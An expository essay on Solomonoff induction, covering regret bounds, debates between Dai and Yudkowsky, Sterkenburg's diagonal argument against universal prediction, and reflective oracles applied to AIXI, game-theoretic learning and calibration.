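Levin did the same for priors. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that no program can list the computable measures, and describes a mixture of exactly those measures as "completely incomputable". Levin's class is slightly larger. Take any machine that writes output it cannot erase, feed it coin tosses, and let νᵢ(x) be the probability that the output of machine i begins with x. Every machine yields a semimeasure in this way, so nobody has to check in advance which machines will stall. A program can list all the machines and compute rising lower bounds on every νᵢ(x).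 A weighted sum of rising lower bounds also rises, so the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

is lower semicomputable. It is also a semimeasure, and so belongs to the class that it dominates.

Suppose a program tries to output, at each step, the bit to which M gives less probability. It has to compare two probabilities that it can only estimate. If it writes a bit only when the comparison is certain, it may write a few bits and then stall forever. The program is still in the list, but its semimeasure gives no probability to anything after the point where it stalls, so it makes no later predictions that could be better than M's.

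Sterkenburg points out that mathematicians have used this device elsewhere. Per Martin-Löf used it to define a random sequence as one that passes a single universal test, and Vladimir Vovk used it to define the smallest loss any prediction process can achieve, up to a constant. In each case, a best member exists only when the class is widened from the computable objects to the semicomputable ones.

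### M as one of its own hypotheses

With suitable weights, M is exactly such a mixture, so M itself appears among the νᵢ. As a hypothesis, it says that someone fed coin tosses to a universal machine and showed us the output. Suppose its weight is w. After data x, Bayes' rule changes this weight to

w·M(x)/M(x) = w.

If the learner starts with a probability of 1/1,000 that the data come from M, that probability is still 1/1,000 after a million bits, whatever they are. No data can confirm or refute this hypothesis. Removing it and rescaling the other weights would leave every forecast unchanged, just as the hypothesis that matched the learner's own forecast had no effect on that forecast.

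M's membership in its own class therefore gives a learner no information about itself. It matters because it shows that the class has a best member, up to a constant factor. It does not imply that the class contains every hypothesis that refers to M. The program that represents M in the list outputs lower bounds on M(x). A hypothesis that depends on M's forecasts needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which those bounds do not determine.

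### The regret bound on every sequence

M is a mixture that contains every computable predictor. Like any mixture, it gives every string at least w times the probability that a predictor of weight w gives it, so its regret against that predictor is at most −log₂ w bits. If a computable rival has weight 2^(−5,000), M's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than 5,000 bits, even if an uncomputable process produced the data.

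Hutter applies this to a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. No computable hypothesis has exactly the right bias. But Laplace's rule is computable, and its expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the bias by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. For a bias near 0.3, the excess is under 10 bits after a million tosses. M's excess is at most that figure plus a constant for the program that computes Laplace's rule. In general, M predicts any source, even an uncomputable one, at least as well as any computable predictor does, up to such a constant.

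The bound on log loss sometimes also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a learner always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M. Each wrong guess then adds at least one bit of log loss. On a computable sequence with weight 2^(−100), M's total loss is at most 100 bits, so the learner makes at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

For random data, Hutter proves a bound on losses from decisions. Let L be the total loss that someone who knows the true source can expect, when the loss in each round is between 0 and 1. If the source has weight w, the expected total loss of a learner using M is at most

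(√L + √(2 ln(1/w)))².

With w = 2^(−100) and L = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,024,000, or 2.4% more than L. Unlike the bound on log loss, it requires the data to come from a hypothesis in the mixture.

### Computable reasoning about the uncomputable

In 2009, Yudkowsky used the regret bound to answer Dai's argument from Berry's paradox. Dai and Demski had objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't: "It's trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe." Even when people reason about halting oracles or uncomputable physics, the mixture already includes their forecasts if a computer could simulate their reasoning.

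A physicist might believe that nature contains a halting oracle and predict its answers by searching for proofs, guessing when she finds none. If a 5,000-bit program could reproduce her forecasts, M's total loss over her career would exceed hers by at most about 5,000 bits. Even if the oracle is real and M gives that hypothesis no weight, her belief cannot give her a larger advantage.

Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M at prediction. But he asked what would happen if people could attach uncomputable devices to themselves and think with them. Their forecasts would no longer come from a program, so the bound would not cover them.

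Demski objected that the argument does not single out M. Some uncomputable priors dominate M, and they also match every computable rival. One, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, covers a wider range of descriptions than programs with permanent output, but no program can approximate it even in the limit. Demski thought one might still approximate it partially by using a theorem prover to find descriptions that provably converge. Yudkowsky's argument shows that M is good enough against computable rivals, but a defender needs a further reason, such as ease of approximation, to prefer M to the stronger priors.

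### Scoring by correct guesses

Dai then devised a game in which a learner using M loses to a very simple rival that always guesses 0. A being with a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can calculate M's forecasts exactly, always chooses the bit that is less likely under M. The learner guesses the likelier bit, so it is wrong every time.

The rival guesses correctly whenever the bit is 0, which happens infinitely often. If the bits were all 1s from some point on, the sequence would be computable, M would come to favour 1, and the being would write a 0. The rival's lead in correct guesses therefore grows without limit.

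Yudkowsky replied that the proper score is log loss, and that on this score M cannot fall behind without limit. Laplace's rule can stand in for M to show how far the two scores can diverge. The sequence that defeats it is 101010…, and if the rule guesses 0 when the two bits are equally likely, it is wrong every time. After 1,000 bits:

| Predictor | Correct guesses | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
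| Laplace's rule | 0 | 1,005 |
| Always 0, with probability 0.6 | 500 | 1,029 |
| Always 0, with certainty | 500 | infinite |
| Fair coin | no guess | 1,000 |

"Always 0" beats Laplace 500 to 0 on correct guesses but loses on log loss, because Laplace's forecasts are never far from one half, so each of its errors adds little to its loss.

Yudkowsky expected M's forecasts on the adversary's sequence to approach one half as well, and the regret bound proves that they do. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis has weight 2^(−10) in M. The coin loses exactly one bit per step. M loses at least one bit per step, because it gives the bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, but its total loss can never exceed the coin's by more than 10 bits. When M gives that bit a probability of 0.4, it loses 0.32 bits more than the coin, so it can make at most 31 forecasts that bad. It can make at most 343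 forecasts with a probability of 0.49 or lower.

Dai pointed out that some of the standard theorems about M do count errors, and cited one of Hutter's. But those theorems assume that the data come from a source in the mixture, and the adversary is not in it. Yudkowsky thought that such an adversary proved little, because an environment that can predict a decision procedure perfectly can always place the tiger behind the door the procedure will choose, and almost any other procedure will then do better. He was right. The same adversary would defeat any rule that has to name one bit, so its success reveals no particular fault in M. Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case in which a computable decision-maker outperforms M by an unbounded margin.

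### Payoffs in busy-beaver numbers

Dai also questioned whether a computable person's beliefs have to be computable. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number that any program of size n can print before halting. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because BB(n) eventually grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100). The person knows that this is more than 1 without being able to calculate either number, and can bet accordingly.

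Yudkowsky asked whether this meant using inconsistent probabilities. Demski suggested that such probabilities were incompletely specified, since a given logic can prove only some facts about them. Dai said he meant a consistent, formally defined but uncomputable probability function. A computable agent can sometimes prove that one action has a higher expected payoff than another under that function, even if it cannot calculate either payoff. Dai concluded that M was not guaranteed to be best for either beliefs or decisions.

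His example does not establish this, however, because BB(100) is a particular integer and some program prints it. A hypothesis that gives the next symbol a probability of 1/BB(100) is therefore computable and already has a weight in M, although we may be unable to tell which program computes it. Beliefs fall outside the mixture only if they depend on infinitely many such numbers.

A second game of Dai's meets that condition and has no adversary. The data are runs of 1s, with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by single 0s. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100). After the first few runs, a person who understands the sequence bets on 1 every time, because each new run is so long that the payments from it add up to far more than the single unit a bet on 0 could win at its end.

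A learner using M bets on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100). Hutter proves that after n 1s in a row, M's probability for a 0 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, so the probability is higher when n has a short description. For example, M gives a 0 a higher probability after 2^20 repetitions than after a typical number of similar size. In Dai's game, the learner has already seen the earlier runs, so a position such as twice the length of the last run has a very short description. The learner bets on 0 there and wins nothing. It also fails to bet on 0 at the true end of each later run, because that position takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier runs.

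The learner loses 2^(−100) on each mistake, and fewer than 2^100 positions in a run have descriptions under 100 bits, so it loses at most about one unit per run. But there are infinitely many runs, so the total loss has no limit. The regret bound still holds, since giving a probability of 2^(−90) to a 0 that does not appear adds less than 2^(−89) bits of log loss. The bets depend on differences between tiny probabilities, and these differences barely affect log loss. Hutter's bound on decisions does not apply, because no computable source generates the runs.

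Dai recognised that the losses become extremely rare, and suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a slowly growing sequence. Each run's length would be the smallest integer whose complexity, given the earlier lengths, is more than 100 bits. But this places the breaks almost exactly where M's probability for a break first becomes too low to justify a bet on 0, which makes the data nearly as adversarial as the hypercomputer's.

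The busy beaver game gives Yudkowsky the kind of case he asked for. M's forecasts can fall behind those of any given computable rival by only a bounded amount, but a learner that acts on M's forecasts can lose without limit to a person who acts on a proof. The person's advantage depends on knowing how the data arise and on finding a proof about payoffs. Dai admitted that he had no theory of what to do when neither action can be proved better, and he described this as a problem of mathematical uncertainty.

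### Why M's forecasts leave the class

The defence so far treats M as one predictor competing with others. Sterkenburg objects that a prediction method consists of forecasts, and that M's forecasts fall outside the class that M belongs to. His proof uses the sequence of long runs of 1s broken by single 0s, and the regret bound determines exactly where the contradiction appears.

Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds on M's forecasts and used them to build that sequence. If the first bound to pass 1/2 is the one after 111, the program writes 1110. If the next bound to pass 1/2 is the one after 11101111, it extends this to 111011110, and so on forever. The sequence is computable, so it has some weight in M, say 2^(−500). At each 0, M had assigned probability above 1/2 to a 1, so it loses more than one bit. By the 500th 0 it has lost more than 500 bits, which contradicts the regret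 bound. So no program can produce these lower bounds.

The program needs runs of 1s because lower bounds can confirm that a forecast is above 1/2 but never that it is below. If the program simply looked for the likelier next bit, it might wait forever, since M's two forecasts can add up to less than 1 and both may be under 1/2. A long enough run guarantees that a forecast exceeds 1/2. The proof also needs bounds that never fall. With only provisional estimates, the program might write a 0 after an estimate that later dropped below 1/2, and M need not lose a bit there. This is why M's forecasts can still be limit computable.

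*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits this proof to Sterkenburg and calls it "much simpler and more elegant" than Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof, which relied on M's failure to learn certain partial patterns. Sterkenburg's proof assumes very little about M. It shows that if a predictor is reliable on every computable sequence, its forecasts can't be lower semicomputable.

Solomonoff corrected for M's missing probability by rescaling its forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1. Leike and Hutter note that the rescaled prior still dominates everything M dominates, but they prove that its probabilities are only limit computable, so it no longer belongs to Levin's class. Another correction is to discard the programs that eventually stall. For some universal machines, the resulting prior is not even limit computable, because it depends on which programs will go on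 writing forever.

### Stronger oracles

Counting every limit computable predictor as a possible method does not help, because the two diagonal proofs that Sterkenburg gives take turns at each level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Limit computable functions are exactly those that a program can compute with a halting oracle, so they come third in this table:

| Forecasts allowed | How a diagonal program defeats a candidate for the best method |
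|---|---|
| Computable | It runs the candidate and writes the less likely bit |
| Lower semicomputable | It waits for a forecast of 1 to pass 1/2, then writes a 0 |
| Computable with a halting oracle | It writes the less likely bit, using the oracle |
| Lower semicomputable with a halting oracle | It waits for a forecast of 1 to pass 1/2, using the oracle |

An oracle strengthens the candidate and the diagonal program equally. With a halting oracle, we can define a prior like M that dominates every semimeasure approximable from below with that oracle, and this prior would learn the sequences that defeat M. But its forecasts are again ratios, so computing them requires an oracle for the next level, and a program with the original oracle can build a sequence of long runs that rules out any easier way of computing them. However far we extend the table, no level's best predictor is among the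 predictors allowed at that level.

### An ideal or an impossibility

Sterkenburg compares the defence of M with Hans Reichenbach's justification of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. The regret bound seems to make this precise, since M does well whenever some computable predictor does. Considering only computable predictors is easier to justify than considering only computable worlds, because people have to be able to carry out their methods, and that requirement doesn't apply to natural processes.

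But the justification requires M to be a method that someone could follow. In each round, a user must stop the approximation and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and has its own diagonal sequence, so it loses M's guarantee. If no program decides, the user needs an ability that nobody has under the argument's own assumptions. Sterkenburg argues that if a defender drops the requirement and values M only for its reliability, a mixture of the computable measures alone would do as well. That mixture is simpler to define, makes a more natural assumption about the data and has no missing probability. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

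Defenders hold that M can be the right ideal even if nobody can use it. Hutter, following Solomonoff, calls it a "gold standard" and lists data compressors and several simplicity-based statistical methods as rough approximations. He concedes that M's forecasts on short sequences depend on the choice of universal machine, that the constants in the theorems can matter, and that practical approximations are crude. He thinks background knowledge reduces the dependence on the machine, because if the learner sees a large body of scientific data first, every sequence it has to predict is effectively long.

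Neth argues that the usual defenses of Solomonoff's prior conflict. Defenders answer the complaint that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine by saying that priors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, provided the data come from a computable source. They answer the complaint that the prior is uncomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not come to agree, so a person who uses one cannot rely on convergence to remove the effect of the choice of machine.

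Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine for which that predictor approximates M within some limit on computing time. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine, and the regret bound gives no reason to prefer one machine. He also questions whether M's success supports a preference for simplicity. The guarantee comes from dominance, which M would keep under any computable set of positive weights on the hypotheses, including one that does not obviously favour short programs.

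Sterkenburg's conclusion is the stronger one if a method has to be something a learner can carry out. Calling M an ideal does not rebut it, because every approximation lacks the property that made M ideal. The regret bound still limits criticism of M, because the total advantage of any computable way of reasoning over M, measured by log loss, is no more than a constant. This answers the objection that M misses a computable hypothesis about its own definition. The bound does not cover hypotheses that use M's forecasts, since M need not give those hypotheses any weight.

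## Reflective oracles and hypotheses built from the learner's own forecasts

A learner with a halting oracle can handle M's forecasts, but it has the same difficulty with its own forecasts that M had. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this happens with any oracle whose answers are fixed. A reflective oracle avoids the problem by answering some questions at random. A learner with a reflective oracle can give weight to hypotheses that use its own forecasts, and its regret against them is bounded.

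### The query and the reflection condition

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed the device for games between programs. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that has the other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, both run forever. The players also cannot both correctly predict fixed choices, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

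A query to the oracle consists of a program T, a history σ of bits and a threshold p. It asks:

On input σ, does T output 1 with probability greater than p?

T may toss coins, and it may send queries to the same oracle. Suppose T always halts with a 0 or a 1, and let q be its probability of outputting 1. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every such query,

- it answers yes when q > p;
- it answers no when q < p;
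- it answers yes with some fixed probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1, when q = p.

Each answer is an independent draw, even when the query is repeated.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can query the oracle about its own output. Suppose a program T queries whether its probability q of outputting 1 is above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If q were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes, so T would always output 0 and q would be 0. If q were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no, and q would be 1. Only q = 0.3 is consistent, and since T outputs 1 only after a no, the oracle must answer no 30% of the time and yes 70%. Fallenstein and colleagues give the version with a threshold of 1/2, where the oracle's answer is a fair coin toss.

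The condition does not always determine the oracle's answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then q can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the reflective oracle.

The definition also leaves some of the oracle's answers open when a program may run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts, the oracle answers every query about T as if T output 1 with probability q, for some fixed q between 0.5 and 0.7. The remaining 0.2 can be split between the two outputs in any proportion.

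### Why a reflective oracle exists

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, we look for a consistent pair of infinite tables. One table lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. Any pair of tables permits certain new pairs, according to two rules. A new yes-probability must be 1 if the old output probability is above the query's threshold and 0 if it is below, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 at a tie. A new output probability is found by following the program for one step. If the step is a coin toss, for example, the new value is the average of the old values for the two possible next states, and if the step is a query, that average is weighted by the old yes-probability. If a pair is among the new pairs it permits, it describes a reflective oracle.

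Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the permitted pairs always to form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two permitted pairs is also permitted. Randomised answers satisfy this requirement. If the oracle had to answer a plain yes or no at a tie, the only permitted values would be 0 and 1, and the theorem would not apply. In the 0.3 example, the yes-probability jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes 0.3, while T's construction requires it to equal 1 − q. Both conditions can hold only if the yes-probability can be 0.7 when q = 0.3.

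This proof gives no way to find the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend their method to programs with more than two possible outputs. The method is a search:

1. List all possible queries in order.
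2. At stage k, write down yes-probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k).
3. Run the programs in those queries for k steps each, and reject the table if the results already contradict it.
4. If the table passes, extend it to k + 1 queries, changing the old entries by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

The search never runs out of tables, because rounding the answers of an actual reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables to try, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. But nobody running the search can tell whether a later check will reject the current table.

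### A learner that belongs to its own class

Given a reflective oracle O, Kusum studies the class of hypotheses that programs with access to O can express. Each program takes the history and outputs the next bit, and O fills in any missing probability, so the class contains no semimeasures. A program can find another program's next-bit probability q by binary search, querying O first at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow q down to an interval of width 1/1,024. O may answer randomly when q exactly equals the threshold, but the search converges to q whichever answer it gives.

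Kusum uses a construction from Wyeth and colleagues to obtain a predictor, ξ, that dominates every hypothesis ν in the class with a weight of at least 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of an oracle program for ν. Like M, ξ belongs to the class it dominates, but programs in ξ's class can also compute its forecasts to any tolerance, which programs in M's class cannot do for M's forecasts.

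An example with a few hypotheses shows how the oracle removes the contradiction that diagonalisation causes. Suppose a learner gives weight 1/5 to the hypothesis "the next bit will be the one to which this learner gives less probability", and its other hypotheses together forecast a 1 with probability 0.55. If the contrary hypothesis writes a 1 with probability d, the learner's forecast is

p = 0.2·d + 0.8·0.55 = 0.2·d + 0.44.

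If p is above 1/2, then d is 0 and p is 0.44. If p is below 1/2, then d is 1 and p is 0.64. The equation therefore has no solution with definite answers. With a reflective oracle, the learner forecasts exactly 1/2 and the contrary hypothesis outputs a 1 with probability 0.3.

Putnam's diagonal program loses most of its power for the same reason. Let D query O on whether ξ's forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, and output the less likely bit. D is in the class, so it has some weight in ξ, say 2^(−200). If D generates the data, ξ's expected regret against D is at most 200 bits. Whenever ξ's forecast is not 1/2, D's bit is certain, and ξ loses more than one bit on it. On average this can happen fewer than 200 times. At all other steps, ξ forecasts exactly 1/2 and D outputs a random bit. Estimating the forecast to within a tolerance doesn't help D, because its estimates depend on the same randomised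 answers.

Dai's search for an improbable string runs into a similar difficulty. A program with O can search for a string to which ξ gives a probability below 2^(−10,000), and it can confirm that a string qualifies, which a search based on M cannot do. Suppose the search takes 300 bits to specify. Dominance then implies that the search returns any particular string with probability below 2^(−9,700), since otherwise ξ would give that string a probability of at least 2^(−10,000). The search must therefore choose at random among at least 2^9,700 strings, so its short description does not identify a simple string that ξ has missed.

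### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists faced a version of this difficulty before reflective oracles existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and use Bayes' rule to learn each other's strategies. They showed that the players learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a *grain of truth*. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs over that class.

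Wyeth and colleagues describe a class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best replies to its own members. Each strategy cooperates until a set time or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Once anyone has defected, a player expects defection forever, so the best reply is to defect too. Before then, the best reply is to defect just before the opponent is likely to, which is also a strategy in the class. But the class is tiny and suits only this game. The class of all strategies is too large to have a useful prior. The class of computable strategies is a natural compromise, but a mixture over all of them is not computable, so the best reply to it may fall outside the class.

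With a reflective oracle, a player can ask which of two actions has the higher expected payoff, even when the payoff depends on opponents who ask similar questions about the player. If the actions tie, the player follows the oracle's random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium everyone expects.

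Fallenstein and colleagues treated only single-round games and left a reflective form of Solomonoff induction to later work. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor supplied one the same year. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, credit Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's 2016 paper with the first solution to the grain of truth problem, but say it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class. In a known repeated game, players who reason with this class converge to approximate equilibrium. They also converge in an unknown game if they occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act as if it were true.

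### AIXI and its own actions

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses a universal mixture to predict what it will observe after each possible action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so a world that contained AIXI would not be among its hypotheses, and AIXI could not learn that its own calculations are part of the world.

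Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* uses M to predict the whole history, including the agent's own actions. This does not put the agent's behaviour into its hypothesis class, because the agent chooses its actions by maximising reward instead of drawing them from M. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles a better solution. A reflective version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its own actions can come from one of its hypotheses. Because some reflective oracle is limit computable, a program that the user may stop at any time can approximate this version. They regard the reflective agent's unlimited computation as a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

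In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also want agents to predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent that does this can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, and may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to such agents and introduce an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor oracle*, which answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal mixture. The mixture averages over programs that can consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with their own effect on the mixture.

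| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does program T output 1 with probability above p? | Does the mixture give the next bit b a probability above p? |
| Probability that a program never answers | The oracle divides it between 0 and 1 | It adds nothing to the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
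| Queries per output bit | No limit | The program sets a limit before it starts asking |
| Planning | Any number of steps ahead | A fixed number of steps ahead |

The alternative oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's theory, because programs that stall have no arbitrary effect on the forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, but they do not know whether it is unique for each prior. They present the choice between the two oracles as a trade-off and leave combining their advantages to future work.

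### When M fails to learn that bits repeat

Joint AIXI's difficulty with its own actions can occur even in a very simple environment. Suppose each observation copies the bit the agent has just chosen, so if the agent writes 0, 1, 1, the history is 001111. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that M can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

As Kusum describes it, their construction uses M's predictions to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, M's probability for the correct bit stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The copying rule holds throughout.

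M's regret bound does not prevent this. The hypothesis "even bits copy, and odd bits are fair coin tosses" is computable, so M's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most a constant. The hypothesis loses one bit on every pair. M would lose the same amount if it gave the correct odd bit a probability of 0.8 and the correct even bit a probability of 0.625, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The bound therefore allows M to offset poor forecasts of the even bits with good forecasts of the odd ones. A better comparison would be a hypothesis that copies at even positions and uses M's own forecasts at odd positions, but M need not give that hypothesis any weight.

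Wyeth and Hutter apply the result to joint AIXI. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of copied observations falls to zero. AIXI's original mixture assigns that sequence at least a fixed positive probability, because it conditions on the actions and updates the weights of its hypotheses only on the observations. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

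M's missing probability contributes to the failure. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane also proved that M with Solomonoff's rescaled forecasts learns every computable rule of this kind that gives definite bits. They left open whether it learns rules that give probabilities.

### Rules that revise the learner's forecasts

Kusum shows that a reflective oracle makes the better comparison available. Any computable rule that turns ξ's forecasts into new forecasts gives another hypothesis in ξ's class, because a program with O can compute ξ's forecasts, apply the rule and toss coins to produce a bit with the resulting probability. For example, the rule might move each forecast a tenth of the way towards 1/2, or keep the forecasts at odd positions and copy at even ones.

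The rule has to work with approximations. It can use any forecast to any precision, but it must produce the same probabilities whichever valid approximations it receives. "Write a 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2" does not qualify, because no finite number of digits can establish that a forecast is exactly 1/2. The rule would qualify if it instead wrote a 1 with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

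Let ν be the revised hypothesis and let R be the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule that produces it. On every sequence, and after any number of bits,

total log loss of ξ − total log loss of ν ≤ R + C,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. The rule can refer to the forecasts without including a description of ξ, so R can be small. A short program can gain thousands of bits against a computable prior, but a critic who revises ξ's forecasts can gain at most the length of the revision plus C.

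The copying rule shows how tight this comparison can be. Let ν use ξ's forecasts at odd positions and copy the previous bit at even positions. If the data follow the rule, ν loses nothing at even positions and as much as ξ at odd positions, so the difference between their total losses is ξ's loss on the even bits. If R + C is 60, ξ gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 60 times, and a probability below 0.9 at most 394 times, no matter how the odd bits are chosen.

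### Incomplete models

A rule that covers only some of the bits is an *incomplete model*, meaning one that describes only part of how the data arise. Many useful hypotheses are incomplete. For example, a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis from test results need not predict which patients will come in. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy formalised incomplete models as sets of probability distributions and constructed a forecaster that learns them. Kusum proves a similar result for ξ itself.

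In Kusum's version, a model consists of two computable functions, l and u, which give the lowest and highest permitted probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. For example, a model might say that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 after a 0, and anywhere between 0 and 1 after a 1. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at step t to the permitted interval. If the true source obeys the model, then

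expected total of dₜ² over all t ≤ (K(l, u) + C)·(ln 2)/2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two functions. It follows that, with probability 1, the distance tends to zero.

The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that uses ξ's forecast when it lies inside the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. Suppose ξ forecasts 0.5, the interval is 0.6 to 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7. Moving the forecast to 0.6 reduces the expected log loss by about 0.09 bits. In general, moving a forecast by d to the nearest endpoint reduces the expected log loss by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits, no matter where in the interval the true probability lies. Because this hypothesis revises ξ's forecasts, its total advantage over ξ is limited. The sum of dₜ² is therefore also limited, where dₜ is the distance the forecast moves at step t.

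If K(l, u) + C is 100, ξ's forecast falls more than 0.1 outside the interval at most 3,465 times on average. The true source can be uncomputable, as long as its probabilities stay within the intervals. An appendix extends the theorem to statements about the next m bits, with a bound that grows roughly in proportion to m.

Setting l equal to u gives a rule that specifies exact probabilities at some positions, for example "each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9". The theorem implies that ξ learns every computable rule of this kind. This answers Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's open question for the reflective predictor but, as Kusum notes, not for the ordinary one.

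### Calibration on every sequence

A learner is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it gives about 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian learner gives probability 1 to its own calibration, but that guarantee assumes the data follow the learner's prior. Kusum proves that ξ satisfies a form of calibration on every sequence.

Suppose ξ repeatedly forecasts a 1 with probability about 0.7, but only 60% of those bits are 1s. A rule that lowers forecasts near 0.7 to 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits per forecast. If the rule's total advantage over ξ can't exceed 200 bits, the error can't persist for much more than 6,100 such forecasts. Similar rules exist for every other range of forecasts and for errors in either direction. Kusum's proof uses rules that shift each forecast slightly up or down, and shows that the average error in each range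 must tend to zero as long as the learner keeps making forecasts in that range.

The ranges need soft edges, so that forecasts near an endpoint count for less. Suppose a being with a hypercomputer always writes the bit that is less likely under ξ. As with M, the regret bound against a fair coin forces ξ's forecasts towards 1/2. Kusum's theorem then implies that about half the bits are 1s, so ξ is calibrated on this sequence in the soft sense. With a sharp division at 1/2, ξ would not count as calibrated, because every forecast above 1/2 is followed by a 0.

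A learner can be calibrated without learning any patterns. For example, one that always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated on 101010…. ξ does learn that sequence, because its regret against the alternating hypothesis is bounded. Logical inductors have related calibration properties, some of which depend on how quickly they receive feedback on their predictions.

### Forecasts that describe the whole class

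Kusum also asks whether ξ's forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class. Dominance alone does not guarantee this. Given any predictor that assigns every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are within a factor of two of the first's, but which no program can compute from the first. The construction encodes one bit of an uncomputable sequence in the forecasts after each of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. A data sequence passes through at most one of these histories, the one that ends at its first 0, so the changes never accumulate. But the second predictor need not belong to the reflective class, so this does not show that any hypothesis in the class cannot be computed from ξ's forecasts.

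Using the same histories, Kusum then builds a modified predictor whose forecasts do suffice. Number every pair made up of a hypothesis in the class and a history. For pair n, let p be the probability that the hypothesis gives to a 1 after its history. The modified predictor stores this number as its own forecast after n − 1 1s followed by a 0, where it forecasts another 1 with probability

1/3 + p/3.

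If p is 0.6, the stored forecast is 0.533…, and a program recovers p by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1. Elsewhere the modified predictor makes the same forecasts as ξ. It therefore loses at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits more than ξ on any data sequence. Its class consists of exactly those hypotheses that a program can compute from its forecasts, and the shortest such program for a hypothesis ν has length K(ν) up to a constant.

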